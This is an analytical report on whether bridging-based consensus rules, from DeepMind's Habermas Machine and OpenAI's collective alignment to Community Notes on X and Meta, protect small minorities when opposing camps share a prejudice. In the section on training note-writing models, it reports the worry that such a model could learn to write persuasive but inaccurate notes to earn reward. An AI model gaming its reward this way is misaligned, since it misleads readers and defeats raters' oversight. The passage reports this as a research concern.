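The Habermas Machine, from Google DeepMind, writes new statements intended to win a group's agreement, instead of choosing among those that participants have submitted. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who thought that people could reach agreement through reasoned discussion under fair conditions. Tessler et al. (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it on social and political questions with more than 5,000 people in the United Kingdom.

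The system works with small groups, typically of five people. Each member writes down an opinion on a question. One language model drafts many possible group statements from these opinions, and a second predicts how each member would rank the drafts. The system combines the predicted rankings using a voting method that always elects a draft that beats every other draft in one-to-one comparisons, if there is one. Members then rank the leading drafts and write criticisms of the winner. The system uses these criticisms to produce revised drafts, and the members choose again.

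In the Habermas Machine's criticism round, one person's objection can lead to a new clause in the statement that everyone else is about to endorse. Polis users who dislike a popular statement can vote against it or submit another, but they can't change its wording.

Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators, and rated them clearer, more informative and less biased. Groups were less divided afterwards, which did not happen when people only read one another's opinions. Tessler et al. compared the texts numerically and found that successful statements included dissenting views while respecting the majority's position. Support for the majority's position also grew after the discussions.

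Dissenters' criticisms influenced the wording, but the groups tended to move towards the majority view. Good discussion may produce that shift when the majority is right, but if the majority wanted to restrict an unpopular group, the shift would leave that group with fewer defenders.

The machine aims to maximise the group's approval ratings, according to The Living Library's *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. It does not sort people into clusters or require support from each side, so it is not strictly a bridging rule. Suppose three conservatives prefer one draft and two liberals prefer another. The conservatives' draft wins by three votes to two. A rule that required 60% support on each side would reject it if both liberals disapproved. The incentive to please everybody makes such a one-sided draft less likely, but the voting method does not rule it out.

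"Minority" also has a narrower meaning in this research than in arguments about rights. The GovLab's *The Peacemaking Machine* lists the study's four main questions, including whether the machine fairly represented majority and minority viewpoints. The minority here is whoever holds the less common view within a discussion group, such as two ordinary people who oppose a tax. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tests how well language models summarise thousands of opinions. Its case study on tariffs and on how AI changes people's lives uses a similar definition, counting people as a minority if they think their opinion differs from most Americans'.

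If an unpopular religious minority makes up 1% of the population and the organisers form groups of five at random, about 95 groups in 100 will contain none of its members. All five people in such a group could criticise a draft and approve the revision, and the result would look like full agreement even if the revision was hostile to the minority. The study was not set up to detect this, because the four questions that the GovLab lists concern the people taking part. The system also has no clusters, so the minority could not form one.

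### Later work on model behaviour

*Chain of Alignment* (2024) used a rule closer to bridging. Members of the public discussed online how a model should respond to prompts related to mental health, and the researchers used bridging-based ranking to find objectives with wide support. Mental health experts then wrote rules for achieving those objectives. This method avoids a weakness of Collective Constitutional AI, which asked ordinary voters to predict which instructions would produce good behaviour.

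The resulting objectives had the support of about 96% of the US public. With support that high, a simple count and a bridging rule will choose almost the same objectives, so the experiment could not show what bridging adds. It also could not show much about small groups, because every member of a small religious minority could disagree and overall support could still be 96%. The topic was mental health care, and the experiment did not involve a proposal to restrict a particular group.

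OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, ran a larger international exercise in 2025 but did not use bridging. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes how about 1,000 people in 19 countries each ranked four model responses to each of between five and 20 prompts and explained their choices. About a third of the participants lived in the United States, and all had to read English. A reasoning model then ranked the same responses according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's written rules for its models, and its rankings agreed with the participants' about 80% of the time.

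The researchers looked for changes to the rules that would bring the rankings closer together. In one version, a model proposed changes and kept those that improved agreement with the crowd. In the other, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes, and a model checked them against participants' written reasons. OpenAI's internal reviewers then decided what to adopt. The crowd and the rules differed most on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

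This approach protects a dissenting cluster less than the Polis score does, because a change can improve agreement with the crowd as a whole even if part of the crowd dislikes it. OpenAI focused on preferences that participants shared and left their disagreements for later research, acknowledging that on some questions no single default will satisfy everyone. The method did not identify opinion clusters, so a target group could not be matched to one. Participants ranked answers to prompts that OpenAI had selected, so they did not vote on a proposal to give or deny any group a right.

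The company's review could still have stopped a hostile change, because it weighed the crowd's preferences against safety policy and risks that the data didn't capture, such as mass manipulation. In both companies' experiments, people outside the vote could therefore exclude an attack on a minority. But this safeguard depends on the judgement of moderators and employees, and a bridging rule had been attractive partly because it seemed to need less such judgement.

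*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De et al., 2025) proposes building bridging into the training of language models that write notes. The paper, whose co-authors include Community Notes staff at X, is a research plan and reports no experiment. The models would write notes alongside human contributors, and human raters would still decide which notes appear. A separate model would predict how different types of users would rate a note, and the system would use those predictions to estimate the note's intercept. The writing model would receive a larger reward for notes with higher estimated intercepts.

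Collective Constitutional AI applied its score once, to statements that people had already written. Under this proposal, the model would keep searching for wording that appeals to opposing camps. That could help an unpopular group if the model phrased a true correction in a way both camps accepted. It could also hurt the group, because training on the intercept alone would not discourage unflattering claims about it that both camps enjoy.

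Li and colleagues also worry that a model might learn to write persuasive but inaccurate notes, or settle on a bland, "optimally inoffensive" style. They suggest also rewarding notes that try new approaches, and giving raters AI tools for checking claims. Better checking would help when a hostile claim is false, but it would do little when the claim is true and chosen to embarrass, or when raters on both sides don't care enough to check.

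### What a test of a shared target would need

None of the experiments described here tested a case where both clusters target the same group. The criminal-record statement came closest, but the moderators removed it. The protective principles in the public constitution show that both clusters will support fair treatment in general, but not what happens when a named group needs protection from both.

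Hafid and colleagues used American public discussions of the right to protest, which are a little closer to this report's subject than discussions of AI. One question was what makes a protest appropriate. Each discussion had about 300 participants, so a group making up 1% of the population would have had around three members. Participants voted on only a few of one another's opinions, and software predicted the remaining votes. The dataset would therefore contain few real votes from a very small group, and many predicted ones.

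A proper test would ask participants about a group that surveys had already shown to be unpopular in both clusters. One statement might read, "The chatbot should refuse to help this group advertise its meetings," and another, "The chatbot should give this group the same help as anyone else." The researchers would need to recruit enough members of the group to measure their opinions separately, but also calculate the result with the group limited to its normal share of the votes. Otherwise, the extra members could form a cluster that the group would not have in real life.

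They could then apply majority rule, a threshold in each cluster and the Polis score to the same votes, and train a model on each set of winning statements. Comparing the models' answers to members of the disliked group and to other people would show whether the choice of rule made a practical difference. The 2005 survey gives some reason to expect divided results, since just under half of Americans would have supported a ban on a demonstration by atheists. But refusing a group a chatbot's help is milder than banning its demonstration, so more people might agree to it.

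Such an experiment would also need different moderation, because a rule that removes hateful statements would remove the proposal under study. Researchers could invent a group to avoid exposing real people to insults, but participants would have no old grudges against it, and the test is supposed to measure the effect of such grudges.

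## What data from Community Notes and Facebook show

The public records of Community Notes let researchers study a bridging rule on a large scale. *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) reports that 1.15 million people had submitted about 135 million ratings of 1.88 million notes by March 2025. The records show who agreed with whom but not anyone's religion, ethnicity or party, so they can't directly show how atheists or Muslims fare under the rule. Researchers can use them to check whether the rule stops one-sided notes, what else it stops, and which disagreements it recognises.

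### Most notes stay hidden

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 11.97% of the notes that called a post misleading appeared under the post, and 2.81% were rated not helpful. The other 85.22% were undecided, so they stayed hidden too. Razuvayevskaya, Tayebi and colleagues (2025), in *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd*, found 88.5% of notes undecided a few months later.

*Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) followed 437,396 notes written between November 2022 and July 2024. Only 43,782 of them ever appeared, and 30.2% of those later disappeared as more ratings came in.

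The published share has also fallen, from 13.1% in March 2024 to 8.2% in May 2025, according to *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025). The same paper reports that Meta's version publishes about 6%. A low rate may discourage note writers. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) compared notes just above and just below the threshold for publication and found that authors write more after one of their notes is published.

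A note can be undecided because it has too few ratings, rather than because its raters disagree. A note generally needs at least ten ratings to appear, and *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) reports that 54% of undecided notes had fewer in June 2026. X now lets AI systems write notes, which increases the supply, but only ratings from human contributors can get a note published. *Community Notes Across Platforms* (2026) reports that contributors submitted 1.59 times as many notes in the first half of 2026 as in the previous half-year, while ratings per note fell by 35%. These figures imply that total ratings grew by only about 3%.

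A false rumour about a small group may go uncorrected because few people rate the correction. A lack of ratings can also keep a hostile note about the group hidden.

### One-sided notes rarely appear

Contributors mostly write notes that suit their own side. Andreou and Sirivianos matched nearly two million notes to their writers' positions on the viewpoint axis and found that 71.2% fell on the writer's side of zero, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

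The bridging rule blocks nearly all notes that appeal to only one side. X published only 0.45% of the notes that split raters sharply between left and right but not on a further division discussed below. The formula should produce this result, but X has added so many filters and extra models that the result was worth checking.

The rule also makes it hard for either party's supporters to attach notes to posts by the other party's leading figures. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti report that only 3% of Elon Musk's posts with a proposed note had a published one. For Kamala Harris's campaign, the figure was below 0.1%. These rates may be too low, because people often delete a post once a note appears under it, and the researchers could collect only posts that were still online.

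Bertani and colleagues asked whether bridging also changed how contributors treated one another. They used data on 8,805 notes and 4,367 contributors from the months before and after the switch from majority rule in early 2022. They built a network with positive links where one contributor clearly tended to approve of another's notes and negative links where the contributor tended to reject them. Then they measured how neatly it divided into two hostile groups, compared with the same network with its positive and negative links shuffled. The score fell from 0.740 to 0.649 after the switch, so party-like blocs had become less distinct, but the share of negative links rose from 32% to 39%.

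The same pattern held among contributors who were active in both periods, so newcomers can't fully explain it. The study has no comparison group, so it can't rule out other changes on the platform as the cause. Bertani and colleagues suggest that contributors became more negative because they could earn the right to write notes by giving ratings that matched a note's final outcome, and spotting a flaw is easier than verifying a sound note. But X introduced that reward in September 2022, the last month they studied, so it can't account for much of the increase.

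Weaker blocs may not help a group that both sides dislike. The blocs may have weakened because raters started to judge notes on their merits, or because raters from both camps found more notes they could reject together. The network measures are consistent with either explanation.

### A correction that one camp would not accept

The Los Angeles mayoral primary of 2 June 2026 shows how one-sided resistance can hold up a correction that is easy to check. Posts on X claimed that a late batch of 24,000 votes included none for Spencer Pratt, a prominent conservative candidate. *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* (2026) traces the claim to a delay in the Associated Press's automated feed. The feed added votes for one group of candidates, including the incumbent, Karen Bass, a minute before it added votes for another group, including Pratt, and someone took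 a screenshot between the two updates. Over both updates, Pratt gained 21,870 votes and Bass gained 12,850.

Contributors wrote 60 notes on 29 posts, which together had about 25 million views. Fifty-one of the notes corrected the claim, but none of the 60 appeared on the posts. A university dashboard classed nearly all of them as deadlocked rather than short of ratings.

The essay's explanation is that raters split along party lines. It gives no breakdown of the ratings by viewpoint, so this is an inference, but other explanations are hard to find. County records and the chief federal prosecutor in Los Angeles, who worked for the Trump administration, both contradicted the claim.

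Eight of the hidden notes argued that the false claim was true, so the rule stopped bad notes as well as good ones. But the rumour was already circulating, and hiding notes by default left it uncorrected. The same would happen with a false rumour about a small sect if one camp wanted to believe it.

Election notes in general do worse than other notes. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared them with all notes written from one month before to one week after four elections.

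| Election | Election notes published (%) | All notes published (%) |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 6.9 | 14.7 |
| United Kingdom, 2024 | 8.2 | 10.9 |
| France, 2024 | 12.8 | 16.8 |
| Germany, 2025 | 8.6 | 11.9 |

By contrast, X published 39% of notes about scams, fraud and impersonation, which have few defenders on either side. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti conclude that the system often can't settle polarising claims, whether or not they are true. But they did not check the accuracy of the election notes, and some of the gap could be due to partisans writing worse notes during a campaign.

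Andreou and Sirivianos found a similar pattern in 2026. X published 10.85% of the notes in their data, but only 6.7% of those about immigration and 6.3% of those about Israel and Gaza. Ethnic and religious minorities are often the subject of such posts. But the researchers sorted notes by keywords, which don't show whether a note defended a minority or attacked it, so the low rates don't establish whether bridging helps or harms these groups.

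### Controversial topics on Facebook

Milli, Thorburn and colleagues, in *Bridging in Social Media Feeds Censors Controversial Topics*, studied how bridging affects the ranking of 70 million web links shared on Facebook. A simple version of bridging could raise the quality of the websites at the top of the ranking, but it could also push down links about controversial topics.

Suppose a feed scores each link by the lower of its approval rates in two camps. A recipe has 80% approval in both. A careful report on immigration has 60% in one camp and 45% in the other, and an inflammatory article on the same subject has 90% and 5%. Bridging puts the careful report above the inflammatory one, as its designers hoped, but it puts the recipe above both. If the feed has plenty of recipes, hardly anyone will read about immigration.

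Bridging-based ranking lowers the visibility of one-sided attacks on an unpopular minority, but also of many of the minority's own complaints. For example, a report that a town has refused to rent the group a hall may anger one camp and please the other. Such claims are often controversial because many people dislike the group. Ovadya's worry that heavy-handed bridging could hamper activism applies here, even though the ranking never removes a post.

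Milli and colleagues suggest that bridging may have to account for topic if designers want every topic to stay in the feed. A feed could, for instance, compare immigration links only with one another. News about the minority would then return to the feed, but if both camps were hostile to the group, attacks that both liked would rank above defences that only one liked.

### The sides that the axis recognises

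Bridging protects the riders in the scooter consultation because they form one of its sides. Community Notes defines sides by a single axis of viewpoint. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti tested what that axis corresponds to in 13 countries, including the United States, Japan, Brazil, Poland and Israel.

The researchers placed X accounts on a political map of each country based on which members of parliament the accounts followed. They used expert ratings of the parties to label one direction on the map as left to right and another as hostility to elites and institutions. X keeps raters anonymous, so the researchers could not look up the raters' positions. Instead, they tested whether the politics of a post's author predicted which side of the axis the note on that post fell on.

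The axis tracked the main political divide in every country. Given one note from each side of the axis, the authors' positions on that divide put the two notes in the right order about 81% of the time on average, compared with 50% by chance. The figure ranged from 73% in Israel to 85% in Poland. In the United States, where the divide is between left and right, about 95% of notes on posts by Republican members of Congress fell on one side, and about 95% of those on posts by Democratic members fell on the other. In Japan and Brazil, attitudes to elites also mattered.

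A minority therefore forms its own side only if the country's main political divide separates it from everyone else, which is very unlikely for a group that makes up 1% of the population. A group whose members mostly support one party can still be protected if the party's other supporters are willing to defend it.

### A second line of disagreement

Andreou and Sirivianos asked whether one axis is enough. They refitted the rating model to 212.9 million ratings of 2.33 million notes by 1.07 million raters, giving each rater and note a position on two axes.

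A model with more numbers to adjust will always fit existing data better, so the model was tested on ratings it had not seen, from a later and smaller release of the data. On a scale from 0 to 1, the typical error was 0.377 when the model ignored viewpoints, 0.309 with one axis and 0.290 with two. A third axis reduced it by less than 0.001. The second axis gave no improvement when the ratings were randomly shuffled, so the gain reflects a real pattern.

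To test whether the second axis reflected only the notes' topics, researchers removed all notes on COVID and Ukraine, estimated each rater's position on both axes from eight other topics, and used those positions to predict ratings of the removed notes. The second axis improved the predictions more than the first did. So a person's ratings of notes about guns or climate help predict their ratings of notes about vaccines, beyond what their left-right position can explain.

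The first axis seems to separate left from right. Andreou and Sirivianos interpret the second as trust in institutions, because notes on COVID and Ukraine lie furthest out on it, and people often disagree about whether to believe official sources on those subjects. Immigration divides raters more than any other topic on the first axis but hardly at all on the second. But nobody asked the raters whom they trust, and part of the second axis may reflect region or language. The viewpoint that carried over to COVID and Ukraine also may not be exactly the one Andreou and Sirivianos labelled.

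They then took the fifth of notes that divided raters least on the first axis, those that left and right rate alike, and sorted them by disagreement on the second. Among notes with at least 100 ratings, X had published 71.5% of those with the least second-axis disagreement and 11.7% of those with the most. The minimum matters because notes that divide people on the second axis also attract fewer ratings. Without it, the shares were 45.8% and 2.7%.

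Andreou and Sirivianos find that notes with high second-axis disagreement have lower note intercepts whether the model uses one axis or two, so some of them may simply be less helpful. Adding a second axis would not get them published, because X's rule relies on the intercept. The one-axis model does lose some information, though, because these notes appear mildly unpopular in it even when raters at one end of the second axis support them.

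X could use that information to make its rule stricter or looser. If it required agreement across both axes, people who distrust institutions could block notes, as left and right already can, and even fewer notes would appear. If agreement across either axis were enough, more notes would appear, including some that one political camp rejects. The stricter rule would help a target group whose defenders were concentrated at one end of the second axis, because they could block a hostile note that both left and right liked, but it would also make it harder for the group to get a correction published.

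Adding more axes may not help a very small group. The test for extra axes averages the prediction error over all ratings. A division between 1% of raters and everyone else would hardly change that average, however deep it was. So the tiny gain from a third axis is weak evidence about whether small groups disagree with the rest.

Some groups also lack raters. Notes in Greek script had a median of 19 ratings, against 37 for all notes, and X published 7.76% of the Greek notes. When Andreou and Sirivianos adjusted for the number of ratings, the Greek rate rose to 11.68%, slightly above the overall rate. Of the ten language communities they examined, only Hindi stayed below the overall rate after the adjustment. The rule seems to treat most of these languages fairly, but notes from a community with few raters may rarely get enough ratings to be published.

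### When raters expect the result

Bridging depends on members of the smaller camp rating notes honestly. In September 2022, Twitter gave contributors a reason not to by introducing Rating Impact, a score that rises when a person's rating matches a note's final status and falls when it doesn't. New contributors must reach a minimum score before they can write notes.

*Auditing the Auditors* refitted the model week by week on ratings from June 2022 to May 2023 and compared the periods before and after 1 October 2022. It counted raters on the less populated side of the axis as the minority. This minority shrank from 41.6% of raters to 36.2%, while the majority grew from 58.4% to 63.1%. The minority raters who remained were also closer to the centre, with their average distance from zero falling from 0.522 to 0.413.

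New recruits could have caused these shifts without anyone changing their behaviour, so the researchers followed 1,202 people who were active both before and after the cutoff. In this group, the correlation between a rating and how closely the rater's viewpoint matched the note's fell from 0.79 before the cutoff to 0.53 after it. Minority raters also seemed to avoid difficult subjects, as the share of their ratings that went to controversial notes fell by 7.5 percentage points relative to other raters.

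The study explains this with a simple model in which people compromise between their own judgement and the result they expect:

rating given = weight × own judgement + (1 − weight) × expected result

Raters put less weight on their own judgement when a note is more controversial. Even a slight compromise can change whether the bridging rule shows a note. In the earlier example, the large camp gave Note A an average of 1.0 and the small camp gave it 0.1, so its intercept was 0.35 and it stayed hidden. Suppose members of the small camp expect the note to win and put a weight of 0.8 on their own judgement. Their average rating rises to 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 1.0 = 0.28. The midpoint becomes 0.64 and the intercept 0.44, so the note appears. The rule counts the higher ratings as agreement, although the small camp dislikes the note as much as before.

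If the note attacks a group that only the small camp defends, the group has lost its protection. This would be hard to detect from the ratings, because defenders who give in rate the note much as they would if they had been persuaded.

The main weakness of the evidence is that the new score applied to the whole platform at once, so the study has no similar group of raters who weren't subject to it. The platform also relaxed its definition of a helpful note at around that time, and Elon Musk bought the company in late October. Bertani and colleagues had found the camps becoming less distinct from March 2022, months before the score existed, and interpreted the change as a decline in polarisation. Camps may move closer together because raters are judging notes more fairly or because they are hiding their disagreement, and their positions on the axis look the same in both cases. The drop among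 the 1,202 long-standing raters makes conformity plausible but doesn't prove it.

*Auditing the Auditors* proposes judging raters by how predictable they are, so that they no longer gain by agreeing with the outcome. The platform would first fit the usual model and measure how far each person's ratings fall from its predictions. It would fit the model again, weighting each person by one divided by their average squared error. A rater who is typically off by 0.2 would get four times the weight of one who is typically off by 0.4. Someone in the minority camp who consistently rejects the majority's favourite notes would keep their influence, because the model predicts those rejections.

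On ratings from July 2023 to June 2024, this method reduced the average error in predicting the following week's ratings by 5.7% and the median error by 28%. Better predictions don't necessarily mean better notes, and the researchers could not test whether raters would rate more honestly under the new rule.

The method would protect a camp already represented on the axis, but it shares a weakness with the weighting that Goyal and colleagues proposed. If members of the sect reject unflattering notes that both camps accept, their ratings would look erratic, and the second fit would give those ratings less weight.

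### The most active raters

A small share of contributors give most of the ratings. *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 184 million ratings from 1.3 million people and found that 20% of raters gave roughly 80% of the ratings. In the slightly later data that Andreou and Sirivianos used, the top 1% of raters gave 23.1% of the ratings.

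The busiest raters are also more partisan than the rest. Nudo and colleagues examined notes on posts by accounts with a known party leaning, and checked whether each rater tended to approve corrections of Democrats or of Republicans. Raters as a whole were fairly balanced, with a slight lean towards the Democrats. The most active tenth split into two widely separated groups and leaned towards the Republicans. The measure is based on how people rate, and some raters might describe their own politics differently.

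Nudo and colleagues tested how much the most active raters matter by deleting their ratings and rerunning X's published code. Without the top ten raters, 4,587 of 152,565 published notes, or about 3%, would not have appeared. When the top 10,000 were removed, fewer than 1% of raters, the set of rejected notes overlapped with the original set by only 69%. X normally locks a note's status after two weeks, but the researchers had to switch this off, so the live system may be somewhat more stable.

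Removing ten people can affect thousands of notes because those people rate so many, but each of them still has only one rating on any single note. Turnout could therefore matter a great deal for a target group. In the earlier example, at least 15 of 100 raters had to be dissenting sect members to keep a hostile note hidden. The median note in Andreou and Sirivianos's data had 37 ratings, so six dissenters would be enough under the same assumptions. If a sect makes up 1% of raters and its members rate notes at random, they would supply fewer than one of the 37 ratings on average, but members who look out for notes about the sect could well supply six. Hostile raters can be just as determined. In simulations, Truong and colleagues found that a small minority acting in bad faith could keep helpful notes from appearing.

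## Cases in which opposing groups agree at a third group's expense

In January 2025 Meta announced that it would replace professional fact-checking in the United States with Community Notes. Before expanding the programme abroad, it asked the Oversight Board, its review panel of outside experts, which countries it should leave out. The Board answered in *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*, published on 26 March 2026.

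The Board warned that majority groups may disagree about most things and still share a prejudice against a minority. That prejudice could serve as the "bridge" between them, and their agreement would lead Meta to publish notes that harm the minority. Ovadya and Thorburn had already raised this objection in theory, but the Board was advising on a product that Meta planned to launch in new countries.

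### When the axis misses the division that matters

Meta built its system from X's published code, so its axis is also whatever division best explains past ratings. A technical expert told the Oversight Board that, for example, contributors in a country with a prominent liberal–conservative divide might still rate notes according to how they feel about a football star. The algorithm would then treat agreement between the star's fans and critics as agreement between opponents.

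The Board was most worried about countries where the axis does not capture a division that drives violence. It also thought the danger was greater where few members of the minority contribute, for example because of poor internet access. The formula from earlier shows how the two problems combine. Suppose an ethnic minority makes up 15% of a country and is split evenly between two party camps. A note repeats an ugly belief about the minority. Members of the minority rate it 0, and everyone else rates it 0.70 on average. The baseline is 0.20, the threshold is 0.40, and the penalties are left out.

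| Division the axis captures | Minority's share of raters | Average on each side | Note intercept | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party | 15% | 0.595 and 0.595 | 0.395 | hidden |
| Party | 5% | 0.665 and 0.665 | 0.465 | appears |
| Ethnicity | 5% | 0.70 and 0 | 0.15 | hidden |

If members of the minority rate notes in proportion to their numbers, they can barely keep this one hidden. If only a third as many take part, the note appears. Even then, an axis that separated raters by ethnicity would protect them if zero lay halfway between the two sides, but such a small group is unlikely to define the axis.

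In *Submission to Meta Oversight Board*, Hattotuwa (2025) argues instead that the algorithm needs polarisation to work, so it fails in societies with "cross-partisan agreement on targeting minorities" because it finds no disagreement there. This failure would be safer, since no notes would appear. But a society that agrees about a minority can still be divided over taxes or football. The algorithm will then use that division and publish notes that both sides like, including any that target the minority.

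### The Board's advice and Meta's reply

The Oversight Board advised Meta not to introduce Community Notes in countries experiencing a crisis or protracted conflict. It feared that dominant groups there that share a hostility could agree on notes that incite violence against a third group. Elsewhere, it recommended "extreme caution" where no single axis captures the divisions behind political violence. It advised Meta to start in places similar to those where it already has data and test the system as it goes, rather than exclude every country with such divisions. Experts also told the Board that nothing technical prevents the algorithm from using several axes at once. The second axis measured on X suggests that it could.

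The Board wanted Meta to give more weight to harm the programme might cause than to harm it might fail to prevent. A published note attacking a minority would therefore count for more than a missing correction. That ranking suits a company deciding where to launch a product, because the company is responsible first for what its product adds, but an uncorrected rumour can be just as dangerous for the minority.

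The Board was assessing a risk and had no record of a shared prejudice producing a note on Meta's platforms. It drew most of its evidence from research on X, which differs from those platforms in its users and size. Meta gave the Board a few confidential headline figures from the United States.

Some experts told the Board that the algorithm was designed to find limited areas of agreement across perspectives, not to capture every political disagreement, and that notes based on such agreement can still be useful in a society with many divisions. This is a good reply to the complaint that most controversial posts never get a note, but a weaker one to the worry about prejudice, because a hostile belief that both sides hold is also a limited area of agreement.

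Separately from the bridging rule, Meta also requires notes to comply with its Community Standards, the rules for ordinary posts, which it enforces with automated systems and human reviewers. A note containing a slur could be rejected under them even if both camps liked it. But the standards protect groups only from content they prohibit, and Hattotuwa points out that Meta's revised rules on hateful conduct allow users to call LGBTQ+ people "mentally ill" and immigrants "filthy". A note can also damage a group with a true but selective statistic that breaks no rule. The person whose post receives such a note cannot currently appeal, although Meta told the Board it was considering letting users request more ratings.

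Meta's *Community Notes PAO*, the company's page on the opinion, lists the factors Meta originally suggested for choosing countries, including press freedom, internet restrictions and digital literacy. The factor closest to the Board's concern was whether a country's contributors disagree enough for the algorithm to find consensus between them. A country could meet that condition and still have a minority that everyone else dislikes.

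By 5 June 2026 Meta was "implementing in part" the Board's recommendation. It promised updates on the programme and on any criteria it considers, and acknowledged the advice to hold the programme back from a market until it has reduced the risk of direct harm. Meta did not mention shared prejudice or the single axis in its reply. Just Security's *The Meta Oversight Board's Advisory Opinion on Global Community Notes Rollout* explains that Meta has no obligation to follow such opinions.

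### The evidence from India

The Board gave one real example, reporting that a consortium of South Asian organisations had presented some evidence of harm from a majoritarian dynamic on X in India, where political divisions involve ethnicity, religion, language and caste. The Board called the example limited and did not know how far it would generalise, but found the risk plausible enough for Meta to investigate.

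At that point the Oversight Board links to the Center for the Study of Organized Hate's 2025 report, *X's Community Notes and the South Asian Misinformation Crisis*. The report mainly documents how few notes are written in South Asian languages. Of 1.85 million public notes, 1,737 (0.094%) were in these languages, although the region has about a quarter of the world's people and 5% of X's monthly users. In *How X's Community Notes Leave South Asians Disproportionately Exposed to Misinformation*, Bassett (2025), who directs research at the Center, counts 1,608 such notes and reports that only 37 ever appeared under a post.

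The Trusted Information Alliance, an Indian group that wants professional fact-checking to continue, gave later figures in its submission to the Board, *Community Notes as One Layer in a Multi-Stack Moderation System*. According to the submission, 805 people had written 2,241 notes in ten Indian languages by early December 2025, out of more than 2.5 million notes worldwide. Only 55 of the Indian-language notes had helpful status. Hindi accounted for 1,264 notes and 40 of the helpful ones. None of the 70 notes in Marathi had reached that status.

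These counts are weak evidence about minorities. Hindi speakers are the largest language group in India, so a shortage of Hindi notes affects dominant groups too. Many Indians also write and rate notes in English. The counts do show that a false post in an Indian language will probably stay uncorrected, whoever it is about.

The Center's two examples of abuse don't show a shared prejudice either. One draft note, in Hindi, called voters of the opposition Congress party "Italian-mafia supporters", and the other, in Urdu, insulted the Pakistani police. Neither target is a marginalised minority, and neither note appeared. The Center reports that the bridging test stopped one of them, so the test worked as intended against a partisan attack. Bassett writes only that an insult "could theoretically" get through if opposing groups shared the same animosity.

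The report is also unreliable about how the algorithm works. It says the 0.40 threshold means that 40% of raters must find a note helpful, but the threshold applies to the note intercept. It also says that about 65% of English notes pass both tests, which can't be true of all English notes because X publishes only around a tenth of notes overall. The Board was right to treat this evidence cautiously.

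There is better evidence of harm from missing notes. During India's 2024 election, the news agency ANI posted a speech in which a minister from the governing Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) claimed that the Congress manifesto promised to redistribute wealth to Muslims. Hasan reports in Logically Facts, a fact-checking site, that fact-checkers had widely debunked the claim and that contributors proposed notes, but none appeared. The Trusted Information Alliance describes a similar post aimed at a particular section of the population. A contributor's note citing a fact-check was still waiting for support from other viewpoints.

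The Indian fact-checking site BOOM found during the same election that contributors could not agree on what counted as fact, opinion or misinformation. In these cases, disagreement between the two camps left Muslims and others exposed. The result might have been worse if both camps had been hostile to them, but ordinary polarisation was enough to leave the rumour uncorrected.

### Notes against measures for marginalised castes

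A series of notes in 2026 comes closer to what the Board feared. That January, India's university regulator issued rules against caste discrimination on campus. Upper-caste protesters objected that the rules treated only students from disadvantaged castes and similar groups as possible victims, and so presumed that only upper-caste Hindus discriminate. Times Higher Education's *India's new caste bias regulations have resulted in turmoil* reports that most of these protesters vote for the BJP, as do many lower-caste Indians. The Supreme Court suspended the rules on 29 January.

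Around the same time, notes critical of caste-based measures began to appear under posts by the country's leaders. The home minister, Amit Shah, had credited the prime minister, Narendra Modi, with giving the "first right" over national resources to the poor, Dalits (castes once treated as untouchable), backward classes and tribal communities. NewsDrum found at least four notes displayed on the post. One accused the government of "appeasement" of these groups and violating the constitution's guarantees of equality. Another complained of "step-motherly treatment" of citizens outside the categories eligible for special measures.

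These are political arguments more than corrections. The legal argument is also incomplete, because Article 15 of the constitution expressly allows special provision for disadvantaged castes and tribes. A reader who didn't know that would have learned only part of the truth from a note that the platform presents as added context.

On 11 April 2026 Modi posted a tribute to Jyotiba Phule, a nineteenth-century campaigner against caste. According to The Observer Post's *Narendra Modi's Tribute to Jyotiba Phule Sparks Row on X*, notes under the tribute called Phule "anti-Hindu", and one described his work as a "theological assault" on Hinduism and its scriptures. An earlier note, which later disappeared from the post, had claimed that government policies on social justice violated the constitution.

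The Mooknayak, a news site that reports on marginalised communities, alleges in *The Dark Side of X's Fact-Checking* that members of a coordinated right-wing faction build up credibility as raters and then push notes onto posts by people who support the university rules. Its examples include a note that used caste slurs against Laxman Yadav, a social activist, and an abusive note about Shah. The article includes screenshots of notes but no data on who rated them.

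### Shared dislike, missing raters or coordination

If both camps dislike measures for Dalits, the rule worked as designed and found real agreement. The camps needn't have the same motive. An opposition supporter might rate the note under Shah's post helpful because it embarrasses the government, while an upper-caste BJP voter might do so because it opposes special treatment. Dalits and others whom the measure would help then lose out because people with different aims agree, much as with a package of two bans. Some raters may believe that the law should treat every caste alike. Sniderman's respondents similarly appealed to a principle, women's rights, when they opposed a Muslim meeting.

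The same notes could appear without much public hostility if few members of the affected groups rate notes. The groups in Shah's post are large. The 2011 census classed about a quarter of Indians as Dalit or tribal, and surveys put the other backward classes at around two-fifths. If notes against these groups' interests win support on both sides of the axis, the raters may differ greatly from the population. Upper-caste users with good English could fill both sides and disagree fiercely about Modi, while hardly any Dalits rate notes. This is a guess, because X doesn't record caste, but the tiny number of contributors in Indian languages makes it more plausible.

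Coordination alone explains less than The Mooknayak suggests. The site estimates that 500 to 600 rapid ratings can push a note through, but under a bridging rule, ratings from a single camp shouldn't be enough. A coordinated faction would also need accounts on the other side of the axis, and to get them there it would have to rate other notes as that side does.

A few accounts might be enough to make a hidden note appear. In the earlier example, the large camp gave Note A an average rating of 1.0 and the small camp of 20 gave it 0.1, which left the note hidden with an intercept of 0.35. If five accounts with the small camp's rating history rated the note 1.0, that camp's average would rise to (20 × 0.1 + 5 × 1.0)/25 = 0.28, the intercept would rise to 0.44, and the note would appear.

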